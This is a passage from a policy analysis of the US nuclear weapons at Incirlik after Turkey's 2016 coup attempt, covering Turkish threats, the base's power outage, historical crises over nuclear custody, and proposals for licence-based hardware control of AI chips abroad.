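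The most explicit threats came in December 2019, when Congress was pressing for sanctions over the S-400. Çavuşoğlu said on 11 December that Turkey might ask the Americans to leave Incirlik if they imposed sanctions, according to Daily Sabah (2019). Four days later Erdoğan threatened to close both Incirlik and Kürecik, a radar station in eastern Turkey that gives NATO early warning of missiles. He promised to respond "in the framework of reciprocity", according to DW's *Turkey threatens to close strategic bases to US military* (2019). The American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he would have to ask his Turkish counterpart how serious the threat was (Daily Sabah's *US seeks clarification on Turkey's warning over air bases* (2019)).

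The Times of Israel's *Turkey's Erdogan threatens to shutter 2 strategic US military bases* noted that Erdoğan had regularly raised the possibility of closing the bases before. In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency and some of its officials, and Turkey closed neither base. The threat may have delayed or softened the sanctions, but it did not prevent them.

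Turkey's repeated threats to cut off access also gave the United States a reason to rely less on Incirlik. Muñoz (2017), *Ex-envoy Says U.S. Should Prepare to Lose Turkish Base*, reports that Eric Edelman, a former ambassador to Turkey, wanted Washington to prepare for losing the base or choosing to leave. Edelman said in October 2017 that Turkey had tried several times since the coup attempt to show that it could cut off access at any time. Zanotti and Thomas cite reports that possible American military expansion in Greece, Cyprus and Jordan might be connected with concerns about Turkey. Each new site would make a closure of Incirlik less disruptive for the United States.

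### Whether anyone bargained with the bombs

None of the Turkish statements cited here is an offer to protect, release or hold the bombs in exchange for something. Ministers talked about closing the base, ending access and stopping flights. An American official, not a Turkish one, called the bombs Erdoğan's hostages, in a remark quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Most of this evidence is in English, so it may miss remarks in the Turkish press, and a private hint would have left no public record.

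The closest thing to an exception came in November 2019, between the American official's remark and Erdoğan's threat to close the bases. Casin, then a presidential adviser, said the tactical nuclear weapons at Incirlik showed that Turkey "continues to support the value of the NATO organization" (Jones (2019), in *US Military Base in Turkey Has Uncertain Future*). He attached no demand to the remark and presented the bombs as proof of Turkish loyalty, though it could be read as a hint that the support might end. An opposition member, Şükrü Elekdağ, started an earlier debate about the bombs in the Turkish parliament, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Turkish Parliament Debates US Nuclear Weapons At Incirlik Air Base*.

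Turkey had good reasons to keep the bombs out of a dispute over the base. It could have threatened to expel them, but many American critics already wanted them gone. Or it could have threatened to stop them leaving, which would have turned a quarrel about a lease into the seizure of American nuclear weapons. It could not easily have made both threats, since the Americans could hardly vacate the base and leave the bombs behind. Turkey also had a precedent for treating the bombs separately. When it shut down American operations in 1975, it exempted NATO activities, which presumably included the nuclear weapons. In January 2017 it could likewise have closed Incirlik to the coalition's bombers without interfering with the nuclear weapons stored there.

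Even so, the bombs may have helped Turkey without anyone mentioning them. If American officials believed removing the weapons would end the alliance, they had one more reason to avoid a break with Ankara. That advantage depended on Washington's reluctance to move the bombs, so a president willing to withdraw them could have ended it.

### Turkey's own need for the alliance

Closing Incirlik would have hurt Turkey too. Zanotti and Thomas wrote in 2016 that Turkey lacked "comparable alternatives" to its security and economic ties with the West. Turkey had relied on those security ties after it shot down a Russian jet in 2015, when fear of retaliation kept Turkish aircraft out of Syria and NATO provided air defence batteries and surveillance planes. In August 2016 Yıldırım suggested that Russia might use Incirlik against the Islamic State, but Zanotti and Thomas thought it unclear how likely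 this was because the two countries disagreed so widely over Syria.

Turkey's purchase of the S-400 shows what it could lose by seeking more independence. According to Zanotti and Thomas, one possible motive was defence against American-made aircraft like those the plotters had flown. Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme, came under American sanctions and reportedly put the missiles into storage. In March 2026, when Turkey was relying on NATO to intercept missiles, officials were asked why they had not used the S-400s against drones. They told Hürriyet Daily News that they choose the most suitable defence for each threat. That July, almost ten years after the coup attempt, Turkey hosted NATO's leaders in Ankara. *NATO weathers another Trump storm but braces for more after Ankara summit* (Gray and Bayer, 2026) reported that Trump recommitted to the alliance there after rebuking several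 of its members.

Turkey seems to have got more from its vote in NATO than from its threats over Incirlik. While Turkey held up Sweden's application to join, some members of Congress were reluctant to sell it F-16s. In January 2024 the Turkish parliament approved Swedish membership. Three days later the Biden administration notified Congress of a possible $23 billion sale of 40 new F-16s and upgrades for 79 older ones.

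## How long the Americans could last without Turkish power

Turkey's leverage over the Americans at Incirlik depended partly on how long they could manage without Turkish electricity, labour and roads. The power cut was only a nuisance, and didn't threaten their custody of the bombs, if they could have lasted for months. But if they could have managed for only a week or two, Turkey could have made the base unworkable without attacking anyone, and the critics were right to worry about a longer crisis.

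The best evidence is "Lights Out", a series of articles that the press office of the 39th Air Base Wing published from August 2016. Each article describes how one squadron or office got through the outage. The press office wrote them to praise the airmen, so it probably played down the problems. The shortages and breakdowns it did mention are therefore fairly credible.

### What stayed on

Incirlik normally drew its electricity from Turkey's national grid. Incirlik Air Base's *Incirlik innovation* reports that engineers finished converting the base to the transmission company's new 31,500-volt system in June 2015, about a year before the coup attempt. The wing expected this to save roughly $3 million a month, partly by spending less on its backup power plant. The plant had therefore probably been running fairly often, and the people who had to rely on it in July 2016 would have known it well.

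Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said afterwards that there had not been enough reserve fuel to power the whole base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Ran Low on Reserves During Power Outage*. Buildings that were not critical to the mission went without electricity. Airmen slept on cots at work because only their workplaces had air conditioning.

The chapel was one of the few other buildings with cooling and Wi-Fi. Nieves Camacho's *Chapel team provides home away from home* reports that people began sleeping on the pews and that the staff brought in about 80 mattresses the next day. On 21 July, Colonel John Walker's wing said that everyone still had hot meals and running water, and that it had set aside "cool spots" where people could sleep and charge their phones (Incirlik Air Base, *Incirlik Continues Operations*, 2016).

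According to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey*, Master Sergeant Derrick Goode told the *Washington Post* that "nothing was ever rationed at any point". He was talking about food and water, but the wing was clearly rationing electricity.

Food would have lasted longer than fuel. Gosier (2016), in *FSS Airmen keep operations in full swing*, reports that the base had enough food for a month and a half, including 90,000 ready meals. At three a day for about 2,700 Americans, the ready meals alone would have lasted 11 days. That was the stock in mid-August, after aircraft had brought in more ready meals during the outage, so the base may have had fewer on 16 July.

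### Fuel for the generators

Before the outage, the fuel crews worked 12-hour shifts supplying the base and the missions against the Islamic State. On Monday 18 July they began working around the clock, according to Incirlik Air Base's article about them. Diesel trucks, each with two airmen who swapped places every two hours, made the rounds of every generator and power plant. Senior Airman Christopher Killian, one of the crew, said that after two days of nonstop fuelling they began to worry about how much was left in the storage tanks. That would have been Monday if he was counting from the power cut, or Wednesday if he was counting from the start of round-the-clock work.

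A C-5M, a very large transport aircraft, brought about 5,500 gallons of fuel in bladders with their own pump. The article does not date the flight. A photograph by Pierce in *Incirlik Continues Operations* shows officers discussing this kind of fuel system aboard a C-5M at Incirlik on 22 July, the day commercial power returned. The caption gives the system's capacity as 3,000 gallons, so a load of 5,500 would probably have needed two bladders. If this was the same flight, the fuel arrived when the outage was nearly over. But the wing had said the day before that it was still receiving fuel, so earlier flights may also have delivered some.

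How long 5,500 gallons would last depends on how much electricity the base was using. A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns roughly 35% of that into electricity, or about 14 kilowatt-hours. Supplying one megawatt for an hour therefore takes about 70 gallons, though this is an engineering rule of thumb rather than a measurement from Incirlik.

None of the accounts cited here gives the base's actual load that week, but Incirlik Air Base's *Incirlik energy action month* allows a rough estimate of the normal load. The base had to save 3% of its energy each year, and its target for 2014 seems to have been about 2.5 million kilowatt-hours. If that target was 3% of annual use, the base used about 83 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 9.5 megawatts. The target may have included energy other than electricity, which would make this estimate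 too high. The load in July 2016 was presumably lower than normal, since many buildings had no power.

| Load | Fuel per hour | How long 5,500 gallons lasts | Fuel needed for six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 70 gallons | 79 hours | about 10,000 gallons |
| 5 megawatts | 350 gallons | 16 hours | about 50,000 gallons |
| 9.5 megawatts | 665 gallons | 8 hours | about 96,000 gallons |

As a partial check, a 2012 photo caption in Sanchelli's *Energy saving starts with education* describes a power plant at the base that had four large generators and used 200 gallons of fuel an hour at full production. If that was the total for all four, the plant produced a little under three megawatts, and 5,500 gallons would have run it for about 27 hours. If each generator used 200 gallons an hour, the plant produced more than 11 megawatts, and the fuel would have lasted about seven hours.

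The C-5M's load was useful but small. Even at one megawatt, it would have covered only about half of the six-day outage, so the rest of the fuel must have come from the tanks or other deliveries. Major Phillip Wheeler, who commanded the logistics squadron, said his fuel flight "shattered daily, weekly and monthly receipt records". Unless he was counting deliveries instead of gallons, the base took in far more fuel than one such aircraft could carry. Most of it probably came overland across Turkish territory, and any that came by truck passed through gates that Turkey controlled.

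The base's jet fuel may also have been a reserve for its generators. A later article from DVIDS, the American military's media service, mentions 37 storage tanks of JP-8 jet fuel. Many military diesel generators can burn JP-8, but it is unclear whether those at Incirlik could in 2016. If they could, commanders would have had to choose between running generators and flying aircraft. James's comment about low reserves suggests that commanders either could not use the jet fuel for power or did not want to.

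### Engineers, contractors and telephone lines

The generators also needed people to look after them. Major Miles Gilbert, who commanded the base's engineers, asked the Air Force's European headquarters for more specialists as one of his first steps after the power went off. He needed them to back up the contractors who kept the generators and the water treatment plant running, he told Sanders (2016) in *USAFE Airmen integrate, coordinate continuing 39th ABW missions*. More than 50 airmen came from other European bases. One remembered getting about three days' notice, so if Gilbert asked for them on Saturday, they probably arrived around the middle of the week.

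Sanders writes that the original purpose was to make up for absent contractors. Pierce photographed several contractors monitoring a generator at the base's power plant on 20 July, so the shortage of skilled workers was only partial. But it affected the equipment that had replaced Turkish electricity, so when Turkey closed the gates, it also made the power cut harder to manage.

Other departments also lost staff. *Lights Out* (Rumbaugh, 2016), an article about the base's fitness centre, reports that employees who lived off base could not get to work during the lockdown. The centre closed for a day and a half, and its airmen helped in a dining hall. The dining halls had more than 160 Turkish employees, and ten airmen from other jobs filled in during the coup period. One of them worked 12 hours a day for 11 days straight. The government's vetting kept many local workers away for most of the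 week.

Telephone and computer signals at Incirlik pass through relay stations around the base, each of which needs power. Rumbaugh reports in the article on the communications squadron that the unit found generator trouble at some of these stations and no generator at one. The airmen found a small generator for that station and set up a schedule for checking the others.

Airman Daniel Josephson, who worked in the cargo section, recalled that it was "really hard to communicate" at first. He turned on his phone's hotspot and immediately got messages from a colleague (Nieves Camacho 2016, *39th LRS deployment and distribution flight provide total package*). The phone was presumably using a Turkish mobile network, which the government could also have switched off.

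None of these problems stopped the base from working. Most were the kind a unit discovers on the first day of an emergency and fixes within a few days. A second outage soon afterwards would probably have gone more smoothly, especially since European Command said it would keep the generators ready. Fuel was harder to fix, because the base could not produce its own.

### The effect on flying

American officials said the outage made little difference to the war against the Islamic State. On Monday 18 July General Joseph Dunford described operations from Turkey as "normal" (Stars and Stripes' *Power at Incirlik Air Base off for third day after Turkish coup* (2016)). But three days later Lieutenant Colonel Chris Karns of the Air Force told Military Times that there had been "a slight decrease" in sorties from Incirlik against the Islamic State between 16 and 19 July (Military Times' *Incirlik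 has power again but Turkey mission faces uncertain future* (2016)).

"Slight" may understate the decrease. Turkey closed the airspace for about one of those four days. If Incirlik flew nothing that day and its usual schedule on the other three, it lost a quarter of its sorties. The decrease could be much smaller only if the base flew extra missions after the airspace reopened. But the closure could explain the whole decrease, so the sortie figures do not show that the power cut reduced flying.

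Karns also said that the A-10 attack aircraft at Incirlik had flown fewer hours, while F-16s, F-15Es and B-52s had flown more, helping make up the difference. The increase he cited was for 10 to 20 July, which began six days before the power cut, so it is hard to tell how much of it was a response to events at Incirlik. Officials would not tell the Associated Press how many missions they had moved to other bases.

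Ralph Jodice, a retired general who had commanded NATO's air forces from İzmir, had no doubt that the partial shutdown had affected operations. He pointed out that Incirlik was also a hub for transport flights, which the official statements about airstrikes did not mention. He had less reason than a spokesman to sound reassuring, but he gave no figures.

The official claim is probably right about the war as a whole. It is weaker evidence of how long Incirlik itself could have lasted, because the coalition coped partly by using other bases. Colonel Christopher Garver, the coalition spokesman, called the effect on the ground minimal, but he also said that conditions for the troops were "starting to get uncomfortable" and that the power "came back on just at the right time" (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

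### A longer cut with the airspace closed

The Americans coped with the power cut partly because Turkey let them fly in help even while it withheld electricity. The C-5M brought fuel, and extra generators and more fuel bladders also came by air. The engineers from other European bases almost certainly flew in too. Saturday's airspace closure would have barred all of these flights, but flights restarted on Sunday "after close coordination with our Turkish allies", the Pentagon's press secretary said (Fortune (2016)).

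The power cut and the airspace closure overlapped for only about a day. Killian and his colleagues did not start worrying about the tanks until at least two days into the outage. July 2016 therefore did not show how the base would have managed with no electricity, no flights and closed gates.

In that situation, how long the Americans could last would have depended mainly on how much fuel was already in the tanks, which isn't public. According to Stars and Stripes, it was unclear on 18 July how long the generators could keep the base running. Power Magazine noted that flying in fuel indefinitely would have been complicated. With the airspace closed, it would also have required defying Turkey. The generators would have needed spare parts and repairs too, with fewer specialists on hand to do the work.

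But guarding the bombs takes much less power than running an air base. Suppose, for illustration, that the tanks held 50,000 gallons. That would last six days at a load of five megawatts. If commanders shut down everything except the vaults, the sensors and lights around them, communications and a few cooled buildings, the load might fall to half a megawatt, and the same fuel would last about two months. With no aircraft allowed to fly, commanders would have had little reason to keep the rest of the base running.

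The Americans might have become exhausted before they ran out of fuel. The guards worked through July heat that one sergeant called "just miserable" in Nieves Camacho's article on the squadron. A week of this is much easier than two months, particularly if no replacements can arrive. It is also uncertain how long the water would have lasted, because the treatment plant needed electricity and skilled staff.

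Turkey could therefore have stopped American flights immediately by closing its airspace, whether or not the base had power. Wearing down the guards around the bombs would have taken much longer, probably weeks, and Turkey would have had to block food, fuel and replacements as well as electricity. Washington would have had warning, and time to negotiate or to send transport aircraft without Turkish permission.

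## Other nuclear weapons caught in domestic crises

Nuclear weapons had been caught in domestic political crises long before July 2016. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais 2013) collects case studies of France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. Its chapters on France, by Bruno Tertrais, and the Soviet Union, by Nikolai Sokov, cover three crises that are useful to compare with Incirlik. A fourth took place in Turkey in the 1970s, and most of the evidence for it comes from declassified American records.

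### Turkey and Greece, 1974 and 1975

In July 1974 the Greek military junta staged a coup in Cyprus. Turkey then invaded the island, and the junta fell within days. The United States had nuclear weapons in both Greece and Turkey. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary by telephone that these weapons "had been secured". He may have meant extra guards, removal or something else. This one remark is weak evidence about the weapons in Greece.

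The United States then came into conflict with both hosts. Greece withdrew its military from NATO because Washington did not press Turkey to leave Cyprus, and Turkey closed important American intelligence sites because of the arms embargo, according to *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a Pentagon history by the OSD Historical Office. On 24 July 1975 the House of Representatives refused to lift the aid ban. President Gerald Ford said that day he would fight for the bases in Turkey but could not assume he would save them. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, expected to start losing them the following week (the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) for that day).

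On 9 August the two men discussed security at certain sites in Turkey with General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Censors have removed much of the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) for that meeting, and the word "nuclear" does not appear in what remains. But the subject was almost certainly nuclear storage, because Schlesinger mentioned "de jure custody" and said that any change in procedure would have to go past Senator John Pastore and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

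Schlesinger said that the United States had a small guard at the sites, while the host was responsible for general security. Incirlik had much the same arrangement in 2016. Schlesinger had drafted a cable to the American commander in Europe that would not require the guards to resist by force. In a situation that censors blacked out, the Americans would not fight. They would tell the Turkish government that there must have been a mistake "and get them out".

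Schlesinger more likely meant getting Turkish soldiers out of a storage site than getting the weapons out. The National Security Archive takes "them" to mean the weapons, but Schlesinger said in his next sentence that this approach would avoid "them seizing all the areas", where "them" can only be the Turks. If he meant the soldiers, the passage is not evidence of a plan to evacuate the bombs.

Brown was worried about accidents. When Turkey took over the American installations, a couple of Turks had wandered into "these areas". The American officer in charge of a site was only a captain or a major, and he was free to start shooting if he could not reach his superiors. Brown wanted to allow this only in an obvious raid. He was thinking of a case where a local commander exceeded his authority and it took time to sort out. He probably meant a Turkish commander, in which case his scenario matches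 Van's position 41 years later.

Ford asked for at least 24 hours to think, and the released text does not show whether the cable was sent. Turkey made no move against the weapons.

The 1975 discussion weakens Kori Schake's argument that American troops would defend the bombs ferociously. The two most senior people in the Pentagon preferred that the guards not fight in at least some situations, because a shoot-out with an ally over a misunderstanding could have led to the loss of every site in the country. But Schlesinger also said the worst case would be to leave something, probably the weapons, "in the hands of locals", so his restraint had limits. The guards' orders in 2016 are not public, so they may or may not have included a similar exception.

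Brown also mentioned "joint instructions with Turkey for destruction". Miles Pomper's suggestion that American forces could have disabled the bombs in place therefore had a precedent, but in 1975 Turkey knew about the plan. If Turkey still knew the procedure in 2016, it would have had a better chance of preventing the weapons' destruction.

### The French device in Algeria, April 1961

In April 1961 scientists were preparing a plutonium device for France's fourth nuclear test, at Reggan in the Algerian Sahara. On the night of 21 April General Maurice Challe and three other generals began a revolt in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. About 25,000 troops supported them. The French atomic energy commission had set the test for 1 May because the device needed more work, but de Gaulle brought it forward within hours of hearing about the revolt.

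General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test unit, had orders from Paris to detonate the device, but Challe, who knew him well, telephoned and asked him not to. Yves Rocard, one of the programme's leading scientists, wrote in his memoirs that Thiry was asked to keep his "little bomb" for the rebels because it would always be useful. Thiry gave a vague answer. Tertrais found conflicting accounts of whether he sided with the rebels for a day or was only stalling.

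The base at Reggan was under orders from Paris but depended on Algiers for supplies. On Sunday, news reached the base that the commander of French forces in the Sahara had joined the revolt, and he too pressed Thiry not to test. Some soldiers on the base openly sympathised with the generals, so the base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. The device then had to be moved about 50 kilometres to the test tower. A heavily guarded convoy set off empty, while an engineer drove the device's core to the tower in his Citroën 2CV.

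Thiry detonated the device just after six on Tuesday morning, in sandy winds that would normally have postponed a test. The yield was around one kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18. Nobody at Reggan knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier.

Writers on nuclear terrorism have often claimed that France set off the device to keep it from the rebels, while the terrorism specialist Brian Jenkins later dismissed the story as a rumour. Tertrais takes a position between the two. Three men who had worked with de Gaulle said he wanted to show that he was still in charge. If he had mainly feared theft, he could have ordered the device destroyed at once, without waiting for dawn and a good wind. The people at Reggan were more worried about capture, which affected Thiry's final decision.

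The rebels could not have used the device as a weapon quickly, because its assembly mechanism was built into the test tower and the device was not designed to be moved and detonated elsewhere. They could still have used it to bargain with Paris.

Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk, partly because the revolt collapsed so quickly. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, who assessed the case studies for the same book, are less reassured, because so much depended on one general who seriously considered the rebels' request. If the revolt had succeeded, the rebels would probably also have gained command of the base at Reggan, and with it the device, without having to storm it.

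### The Soviet launch system, August 1991

The plotters in Moscow were already near the top of the nuclear chain of command. They included the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, the security service. On 18 August 1991 they isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea.

Three portable consoles, called Chegets, connected the country's leaders to the nuclear launch system. Gorbachev had one, Yazov another and the chief of the general staff the third. According to Sokov, the two military consoles could normally be used only to confer with the president. But they could authorise a launch if the forces were already on heightened alert and the president had been out of contact for a long time. The KGB cut Gorbachev's communications at about half past four that afternoon, and the power to authorise a launch then passed to the military consoles.

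The designers included this fallback so that the country could still retaliate if an enemy killed the president, but it worked the same way when the president's own bodyguards cut off his telephone.

On the morning of 19 August the plotters raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. A former navigator told Sokov that his regiment near Khabarovsk, in the country's far east, loaded nuclear weapons onto its bombers for the first time he could remember. The crews received envelopes with arming codes and targets. An hour later the regiment reduced its readiness. A submarine commander recalled that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert that day.

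Tertrais and Sokov disagree about how much power the plotters had (Sokolski and Tertrais). In his introduction, Tertrais writes that the chiefs of the three strategic services cut the plotters off from the command system. Sokov argues that the alert order bypassed those chiefs, and that the air force commander, who openly opposed the coup, could not stop the order. Both accounts could be right if the chiefs acted after the morning of 19 August. Sokov's evidence about the bombers comes from a single unnamed witness. He leaves open whether the plotters could have launched weapons without a warning of an American attack, while Pauly and Sagan consider it plausible that they could have.

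Gorbachev got his console back on 21 August, about 73 hours after he lost it. Nobody had to break into a storage site in that time, because the troops looking after the weapons apparently followed orders they received through official channels.

### Ukraine after 1991

Moscow had begun withdrawing nuclear weapons from the outlying Soviet republics in 1990, after unrest in Azerbaijan. A participant told Sokov that a crowd had blocked a runway near Baku that January to stop bombers from leaving with nuclear weapons on board. The lead bomber's crew fired its cannon into the concrete, moving the fire towards the crowd until people ran, and the aircraft took off. The story depends on one anonymous interview, though a second source confirmed the outline. An evacuation from Incirlik might have gone similarly if soldiers or protesters had blocked the runway.

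By the spring of 1991, Moscow had probably removed its tactical weapons from every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The rushed removal caused problems, including poor record-keeping and overcrowded depots.

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia took over Gorbachev's console. He was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan on a special telephone line before using any nuclear weapons, but they had no way to stop him. Ukraine talked about installing equipment to block Russian launch orders to the missiles on its territory, so it was seeking the ability to prevent a launch, whether or not it also wanted the ability to order one.

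Ukraine gained physical possession of the strategic missiles, bombers and warheads without attacking anyone. By the end of April 1992 the officers of the missile and bomber forces on its territory had sworn allegiance to Kyiv. In May the troops at two warhead storage units on air bases did the same, and the remaining storage troops had followed by 1993. Moscow still had the codes and had removed the targeting data from the warheads of the air-launched cruise missiles.

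Ukrainian military experts had studied in late 1991 whether the country could make use of these weapons. They found that the long-range missiles could not hit anything closer than the Urals, so Moscow was too close to target. Ukraine could in principle take control of the weapons, and Russian rocket forces experts thought it could have operational control within nine months. But the Ukrainian experts advised against it, because the country would have had to build an expensive industry to produce and maintain the weapons. The United States also made clear that it would judge Ukraine by whether it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons.

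Kyiv still hesitated, and in February 1992 it stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia, though it completed the transfer in May. Sokov says Russia had received all the weapons by 1994, but elsewhere mentions withdrawals from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan continuing until 1996. Most likely, the governments reached their final agreement in 1994 and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

Ukraine is the best evidence of how well a code protects a weapon once someone else has it. The Russian estimate of nine months is consistent with Rofer's guess that defeating an American lock might take weeks or months, but the locks were different and Ukraine had its own missile industry. Ukraine is also a closer parallel than Incirlik to compute locked with a foreign key, because Ukraine had the hardware and a foreign government had the key. No one knows whether Ukrainian engineers would have defeated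 the locks, because their government gave up the weapons first.

### Foreign guards and divided armies

The table compares the four earlier crises with Incirlik.

| Crisis | Physical possession | Codes or authority | Who wanted the weapon | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey and Greece, 1974–75 | Small American guards | United States | No known attempt; Washington feared a Turkish move | About a year of acute tension | Turkey left the weapons alone |
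| Algeria, April 1961 | French test unit under Thiry | Paris, with the exact timing left to Thiry | Challe, probably for bargaining or prestige | About three days | Thiry detonated the device and the revolt collapsed |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Soviet troops | Gorbachev, then the military consoles | The plotters wanted the launch system, not a particular weapon | Three days | The coup collapsed |
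| Ukraine after 1991 | Soviet troops, who then swore allegiance to Ukraine | Moscow | Ukraine, at least as an option | Two to five years | Ukraine sent the weapons to Russia |
| Incirlik, July 2016 | United States | United States, by inference | Nobody, as far as is known | Less than a day for the coup, about a week for the power cut | The Turkish government won and the bombs stayed |

In Algeria in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1991, the state that owned the weapons was divided. The people in charge of the weapons had to decide which of their superiors to obey, and fences and guards could not help with that. The American guards at Incirlik did not have this problem, because no Turkish officer on either side of the coup could give them a valid order. Foreign custody therefore protected the bombs from the most serious danger in the two earlier cases.

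It created other dangers, as the 1975 discussion shows. The guards were few, they depended on the host for general security, and their own government was unsure whether they should shoot. But the 1975 argument was between two governments, and Turkey's army was united. In July 2016, foreign guards were protecting the weapons while the host country was divided, which was not clearly the case in any of the earlier crises. Greece in 1974 may have come close, but Kissinger's remark is too brief to tell.

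The Turkish tankers at Incirlik resemble the weapons in Algeria and the Soviet Union more closely than the American bombs do. The tankers belonged to a divided state, and their crews received conflicting orders and followed Van's. This supports the view that the bombs were safer with American guards than they would have been with Turkish ones.

The American guards at Incirlik were also unlikely to change sides as the troops in Ukraine did. Many of those troops were choosing which new country to serve, while the Americans still had a government, a salary and a home in the United States. But a Turkish government that overcame the guards and kept the bombs for months would have been in much the same position as Ukraine, holding weapons it could not readily use.

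### What five crises can support

None of the five crises ended in an unauthorised nuclear explosion or, as far as is known, the theft of a weapon. This is reassuring, but five is a small sample. If each crisis had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, five in a row would still pass safely about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Even if the chance were 45%, all five would pass safely about one time in 20. Ruling out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 similar crises without a disaster.

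That calculation wrongly treats the crises as independent and alike. Control over a test device in the desert, a national launch system and bombs in vaults failed or held for different reasons. In his preface to the book, Henry Sokolski warns against drawing specific policies from its cases because their circumstances were so unusual.

The selection of cases is another problem. These crises are well known because someone published memoirs, gave interviews or released documents. Governments may have hidden less dramatic incidents, so there could have been more close calls, though a nuclear explosion would have been much harder to hide. But historians are drawn to crises that look dangerous and may leave out coups in which the weapons were never an issue, which would make the record look too dangerous. It is hard to say whether this effect is larger than that of secrecy.

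Pauly and Sagan suggest asking what prevented a disaster in each case. In Algeria, it was Thiry's decision and the quick collapse of the revolt. In the Soviet Union, the coup failed before the plotters had any reason to use the weapons. Turkey showed restraint in 1975, and nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs there in 2016. The codes clearly made a difference only in Ukraine, and even there the cost of a nuclear programme and American pressure probably mattered as much. The five crises are therefore poor evidence that locks, vaults or guards would stop a determined attempt.

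Pauly and Sagan also ask whether governments learned from their close calls. Moscow learned from Baku and withdrew its nuclear weapons from most of the republics before the Soviet Union broke up. After the August coup, the Soviet leadership also took responsibility for its bodyguards away from the KGB. Sokov concludes that the only sure protection is to move weapons out before a crisis gets out of control, which supports the case for removing the bombs from Turkey. The United States reportedly reviewed its evacuation plans for Turkey after 2016 but left at least some of the bombs there.

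The two earlier coup attempts each ended within about three days, and Turkey's was even shorter. Ukraine's crisis lasted for years and was the only one of the five in which the weapons came under new control. One case is not enough to prove that long crises are more dangerous, but the short crises provide no answer to the Stimson Center's question about a long conflict in Turkey.

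## How AI chips abroad can be held under foreign keys

After 1991, Ukraine had missiles on its territory that it could not use without codes from Moscow. A country could be in a similar position if the AI chips on its territory ran only with permission from abroad. Researchers have proposed several ways to arrange this, and cloud companies already use one of them. The methods differ mainly in how quickly the key-holder can stop the chips and whether it needs a working connection to do so.

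### The published comparison with nuclear locks

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used permissive action links as a precedent for shared control of AI chips. Their aim was to prevent a dangerous training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. The chips would begin a job only after each of several parties had signed it cryptographically. A cryptographic signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. They admitted that this might seem drastic, but replied that nuclear weapons already have locks that several authorised people must open together.

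That description fits the two-person rule, which stops anyone from using a weapon alone, better than it fits the lock. A single American officer could hold the combination, and the lock protected the bombs in Turkey because, as far as is known, the Turks did not have the combination. A chip that needs a licence from one foreign party is therefore closer to the lock than one that needs several signatures.

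*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) instead compares multi-party signing with the two-person rule. The paper rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" methods have production systems or functional prototypes, and "near-term" methods need engineering but no new research. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Ansari took the ratings from published work and did not test any hardware.

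### Licences that run out

An operating licence is a signed file that lets one chip do a limited amount of work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the main parts of such a system, which would work like this:

1. The key-holder writes a licence that names a chip and an allowance, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that nobody can alter.
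3. A meter counts down the allowance as the chip works. It could measure hours, energy, arithmetic operations or clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor.
4. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until a new licence arrives. In one RAND proposal that Ansari describes, it would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

The chips stop when their authorisation expires, so the key-holder never has to send an order to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that such an order might never arrive, because the owner of a site controls what information reaches its chips. They consider expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

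The drawback is delay. If a chip has an allowance *A* left and uses it at a rate *r*, it can go on working for a time

*T* = *A* / *r*

after the key-holder stops issuing licences. Suppose each licence covers 90 days of normal use and the key-holder renews it only when it runs out. A dispute that starts on a random day would find the chips with 45 days left on average, and 90 at worst. Weekly licences would cut the average to three and a half days. But a site with 100,000 chips would then need 100,000 new licences every week, and a fault in the deliveries would stop a customer who had done nothing wrong. O'Gara and colleagues list the right size of allowance among the open questions.

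A licence therefore lets the key-holder deny use of the chips, but only after the current allowance runs out. The site needs no permanent connection, because it only has to receive a new file from time to time. Sastry and colleagues imagine a regulator that decides on renewals and a chip maker that administers them, so the key could be held by two parties, who might disagree in a crisis.

Some of the technology is already on sale. O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel, through Intel On Demand, sells customers licences that unlock certain functions of their processors. But charging for features this way is much easier than keeping a whole AI chip locked against an unwilling owner. Ansari classes off-switches built into AI chips as "requires R&D".

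The most detailed design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each able to halt a piece of essential logic. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of these circuits would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 once designers add the necessary protection. Ansari also cites an estimate that built-in metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, wide deployment would be complete between late 2031 and 2034.

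### Jobs that need several signatures

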